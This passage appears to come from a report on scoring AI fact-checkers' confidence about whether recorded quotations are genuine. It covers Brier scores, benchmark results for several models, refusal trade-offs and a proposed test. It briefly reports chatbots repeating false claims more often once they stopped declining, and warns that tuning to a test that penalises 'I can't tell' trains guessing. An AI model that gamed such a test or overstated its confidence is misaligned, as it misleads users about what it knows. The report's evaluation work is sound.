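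The outcome is 1 if the person said the words and 0 if not, and the score for a test is the average over all its claims. Lower is better. If the person never said the words, a system that gave a 90% chance that they did scores 0.81, and one that gave 60% scores 0.36. If the person did say them, the scores are 0.01 and 0.16. A system that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Squaring the gap makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the true chance is p and the system states q. Its expected score is:

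p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on what the system states, and it is zero when q equals p. If the true chance is 80%, stating 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, and stating 95% gives about 0.18.

A good score needs more than calibration. The table compares three invented systems on a test in which half of the clips are genuine.

| What the system states | How often the likelier answer is right | Calibrated? | Brier score |
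|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | No likelier answer | Yes | 0.25 |
| 90% or 10% | 80% | No, overconfident | 0.17 |
| 80% or 20% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 |

The system that always states 50% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it never separates genuine clips from fakes. The overconfident system is far more useful, but when it gave a clip a 90% chance of being authentic, it would be wrong 20% of the time. Published test results should therefore include both the Brier score and the accuracy at each level of confidence.

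*R2VC* (Dixit and Pandey, 2026) shows how much a separate calibration step can help. Its system checks written claims against Wikipedia and uses a small additional model to estimate how confident the system should be. Removing that model nearly doubled the Brier score, to 0.161.

The alternative is to ask a chatbot how sure it is. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), the number a model gives may reflect a learned way of talking instead of its real uncertainty, and users may trust a precise figure too much even when a system is well calibrated on average. The study used only 99 short questions per model.

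### VeriTaS and the tests closest to what is missing

VeriTaS, a collection of 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations in 54 languages, comes closest to testing confidence on claims with images and video. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (*VERITAS*, 2026) add new claims every quarter so that models can't have learned the answers in training. Only about 0.3% of published fact-checks confirm a claim completely, so the team had language models rewrite false claims into correct ones to make half of the test claims true.

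A system rates each claim from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (acceptable as presented), with 0 for "not enough information". The test score is the average squared distance from the correct rating, so a complete reversal on a claim has a squared distance of 4, and a system that always answers 0 scores at most 1. Dividing the score by 4 makes it roughly comparable to a Brier score. Four language models produced the correct ratings from the original fact-checks, and human annotators agreed with these ratings on 97.5% of 204 claims when choosing between true, false and not enough information.

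These are results for claims from the first quarter of 2026. Systems could use only evidence published before each claim's date.

| Model | Right verdicts, no search | Squared error, no search | Right verdicts, with search | Squared error, with search | Squared error on video claims, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 0.45 | 90% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81% | 0.63 | 91% | 0.28 | 0.33 |
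| GPT-5.2 | 42% | 0.70 | 77% | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% | 0.64 | 83% | 0.39 | 0.44 |

Without search, Opus reached the right verdict much less often than Gemini 3 Flash but had a lower squared error, because it gave more cautious ratings when it was unsure. With search, Gemini was right only slightly more often, and Opus still had the lower error. Ranking them by accuracy alone would have put Gemini first both times.

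Search helped every model in the table. Without it, the average error across the tested models was roughly 0.6 on claims from before their training data ended and above 0.8 on later ones, not much better than answering "not enough information" every time. Two specialised fact-checking systems running on Opus did worse than Opus alone with search, which had an error of 0.18. DEFAME's error was 0.28 and Loki's was 1.64, worse than always answering "not enough information".

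Several models also made larger errors on true claims than on false ones. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 0.64 on true claims and 0.13 on false or misleading ones. Opus's errors were much closer, at 0.16 and 0.20. Some of the gap may come from the rewritten claims, which can be worded unnaturally, though the researchers found no sign that rewriting made claims noticeably easier.

Rothermel and colleagues consider an error of 0.1 acceptable, but none of the models they tested had an error that low. Newer models probably do better, though nobody seems to have published comparable results for them.

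But even a perfect VeriTaS score would not show that a system can judge a leaked call, because the collection has no audio-only clips. Apart from the two Gemini models, the systems received five still frames and a transcript instead of the video, so they couldn't hear whether a voice was Kamala Harris's or an impressionist's. The overall rating covers context, truth and missing information, while a separate score covers the file's authenticity. The squared error also combines accuracy with calibration, so it doesn't show whether the claims a system rated 80% likely were true 80% of the time.

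Other tests each cover part of the problem. *RW-Post* includes "unproven" as a correct answer and has a reference system that states its confidence, but it uses images, not video. Its "unproven" label also mixes claims still under investigation with claims that Snopes rated "unfounded". *Context-Aware Multimodal Claim Verification in Spoken Dialogues* (2026) uses audio, but it tests whether claims made in a conversation are true, not whether a particular person spoke. Its text models tended to be overconfident and its audio models underconfident, and the two types disagreed on 20% to 38% of the test claims. A system that uses both a transcript and a recording therefore needs to calibrate its text and audio models separately before combining their probabilities.

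### Scoring a system that may decline to answer

A system can raise its accuracy by answering only easy questions, so a test has to count the questions the system skips. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* describes this as a trade-off between answering more cases and making fewer mistakes on the ones answered. Testers can compare two systems fairly by setting each one's confidence threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, such as 70%, and then comparing their error rates.

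The choice of score matters because chatbots that stop declining to answer can give more good answers and more false ones. In NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers and declined to answer 31% of the time. A year later they answered every time, and repeated false claims in 35% of answers (NewsGuard, 2025; EBU and BBC). The share of good answers therefore rose from 51% to 65%, while the share of false ones almost doubled.

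Whether the chatbots got better or worse between the two audits depends on how bad a false answer is compared with no answer. Per 100 questions, they gave 18 false answers and left 31 questions unanswered in 2024, compared with 35 false answers and none unanswered in 2025. If a false answer carries a penalty of 10 and no answer a penalty of 1, the total rises from 211 to 350, so they got worse. If both carry a penalty of 1, the total falls from 49 to 35, so they got better. The two years are equal when no answer is about 55% as bad as a false one. For a damaging quotation from a politician, most people would surely put it much lower than that, so the 2024 behaviour was preferable. The two audits tested different claims, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of refusing.

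VeriTaS's scoring implies a penalty of 1 for answering 0 and 4 for a complete reversal, so a system that could answer only −1, 0 or 1 would do best to commit itself once it was more than 75% sure. That threshold is too low for deciding whether to tell the public that a senator made a racist remark, if a wrong answer is ten times as bad as none. The problem is worse in Chomnalez and Marchl's Sora test, which counted an honest "I can't tell" as a failure, just like vouching for a fake. The chatbots gave that answer so rarely that counting it separately would have changed little, but a company that tuned its chatbot to pass such a test would be training it to guess.

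To keep a system from avoiding evaluation by refusing to answer, testers can record its probability for every question, including those it declines, and compute the Brier score on all of them. They can then use the penalties to evaluate its verdicts and the Brier score to evaluate the probabilities behind them.

### Why calibration does not transfer

Suppose a tester assembles 1,000 clips, half of them genuine, and a certain pattern of evidence appears in 80% of the genuine clips and 20% of the fakes. The pattern then appears in 400 genuine clips and 100 fakes, so a system that learns to rate clips with this pattern as 80% likely to be genuine is perfectly calibrated for them.

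The operator then uses the system on anonymous leaked calls, where the prior odds that a call is genuine are 1 to 9. Out of 1,000 such calls, 100 are genuine and 900 are fake. The same pattern appears in 80 of the genuine calls and 180 of the fakes, so a call with the pattern has an 80 / 260, or about 31%, chance of being genuine.

| Prior odds that a clip is genuine | Right probability after the same evidence |
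|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 97% |
| 1 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 to 4 | 50% |
| 1 to 9 | 31% |

If the system keeps answering 80% to the 260 leaked calls, its average Brier score on them is 0.46, even though it read the evidence correctly. That is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Answering 31% would have scored 0.21.

The operator can correct for this if the evidence itself behaves the same way in both settings:

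new odds = stated odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

Here the stated odds of 4 to 1 become 4 × (1/9) = 4/9, which is again a probability of 31%. Real collections also differ in their share of true claims, which is half in VeriTaS and 10.8% among the native Turkish claims. The same evidence that justified 80% confidence that a claim is true on VeriTaS would justify only about 33% on the Turkish claims.

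The correction fails when the evidence also changes. If a new voice generator makes the reassuring pattern appear in 40% of fakes instead of 20%, the pattern's likelihood ratio halves, and the correct probability that a leaked call is genuine drops from 31% to 18%. The operator can't detect that change with a formula and has to test the system again on recent fakes of the same kind.

### A test for recordings of what people said

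A useful test would need several groups of clips, each with an answer that the testers know.

| Group | What the testers collect | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | An authentic clip and a fake with the same speaker, setting, length and compression | Gives a higher probability to the authentic clip |
| Recent events | Clips of events from after the model's training data ends | Searches, and doesn't treat an unfamiliar event as a fake |
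| False denials | Authentic clips with a bare denial from the speaker | Lowers its probability only slightly |
| Cut footage | Real speeches with harmless cuts, and others with cuts that change the meaning | Confirms the words and reports only the misleading cuts |
| Unresolved cases | Unsourced recordings with no other evidence | Declines to choose, and says what would settle the matter |

Matching genuine and fake material matters because a system will use any accidental difference between them. *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* describes a stage when nearly all its native Turkish claims were false and all the translated ones were true, so a model could have scored well by recognising translated text. The project added translated false claims to fix this. It also saved its real news clips at several resolutions so that a model wouldn't learn to treat sharp footage as genuine.

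Testers shouldn't create new fakes of politicians, because the files could leak. They can use fakes that have already circulated to measure how well an AI fact-checker searches for evidence, since fact-checks of those are easy to find. To measure how well it judges the audio itself, they also need recordings of volunteers and clones of their voices made with permission, because volunteers have no public record to search.

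*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 questions from same-day BBC reporting to six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. A test of recordings could also ask questions on the day of the news, then repeat each one after fact-checks appear, as Full Fact does. Comparing the two rounds would separate a system's own judgement from its ability to find other people's fact-checks.

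Testers could measure how a system handles denials by presenting the same clip with and without one. If a bare denial lowers the system's probability that the clip is authentic from 50% to 45%, it multiplies the odds by about 0.82, as in the earlier illustration. If the probability falls to 10%, the multiplier is 0.11, and any politician could sharply lower the system's confidence in an authentic recording by calling it fake. Testers should include true denials too, so that a system can't score well by ignoring them all.

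Unresolved cases need the most care, because a Brier score requires a known outcome. Testers can solve this by making the recordings themselves. Suppose they record 200 short phone calls with volunteers, replace half with clones, and give the system only the files, telling it that half are fake. A system that can't tell them apart should answer 50% each time and score 0.25. If it scores much better, it can distinguish some of the clones from the real calls, so those cases weren't unresolved for that system. If it scores worse, it is overconfident. Testers could then run the same calls again, telling the system that nine in ten are fake, to see whether it adjusts to the prior odds.

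The system should give separate probabilities for the words, the file and the context, since a single score would hide which one it got wrong. Testers should upload the files themselves, use both the public app and the developer interface, and record the model version and date. These steps would answer most of the companies' objections to Full Fact's trial. Testers should also ask each question several times in both forms NPR used, whether a politician said something and why they said it, because users ask both.

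Such a test has to be fairly large. If a system gives 100 clips a rating of 80% and is right on 80 of them, chance could move that share by about eight percentage points either way. With 400 clips, the margin is about four points. Checking five levels of confidence for each of the four forms used earlier (broadcast speeches, campaign adverts, quote cards and leaked calls) would take 2,000 clips at the eight-point margin, if the answers spread evenly. Ten questions about one clip provide less evidence than one question about each of ten clips, because the answers about a single clip are likely to be wrong together.

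Once the clips are public, developers may train on them and search engines may index the answers. Testers could keep each quarter's clips private until the next quarter's are ready, then release them so outsiders can check the old results.
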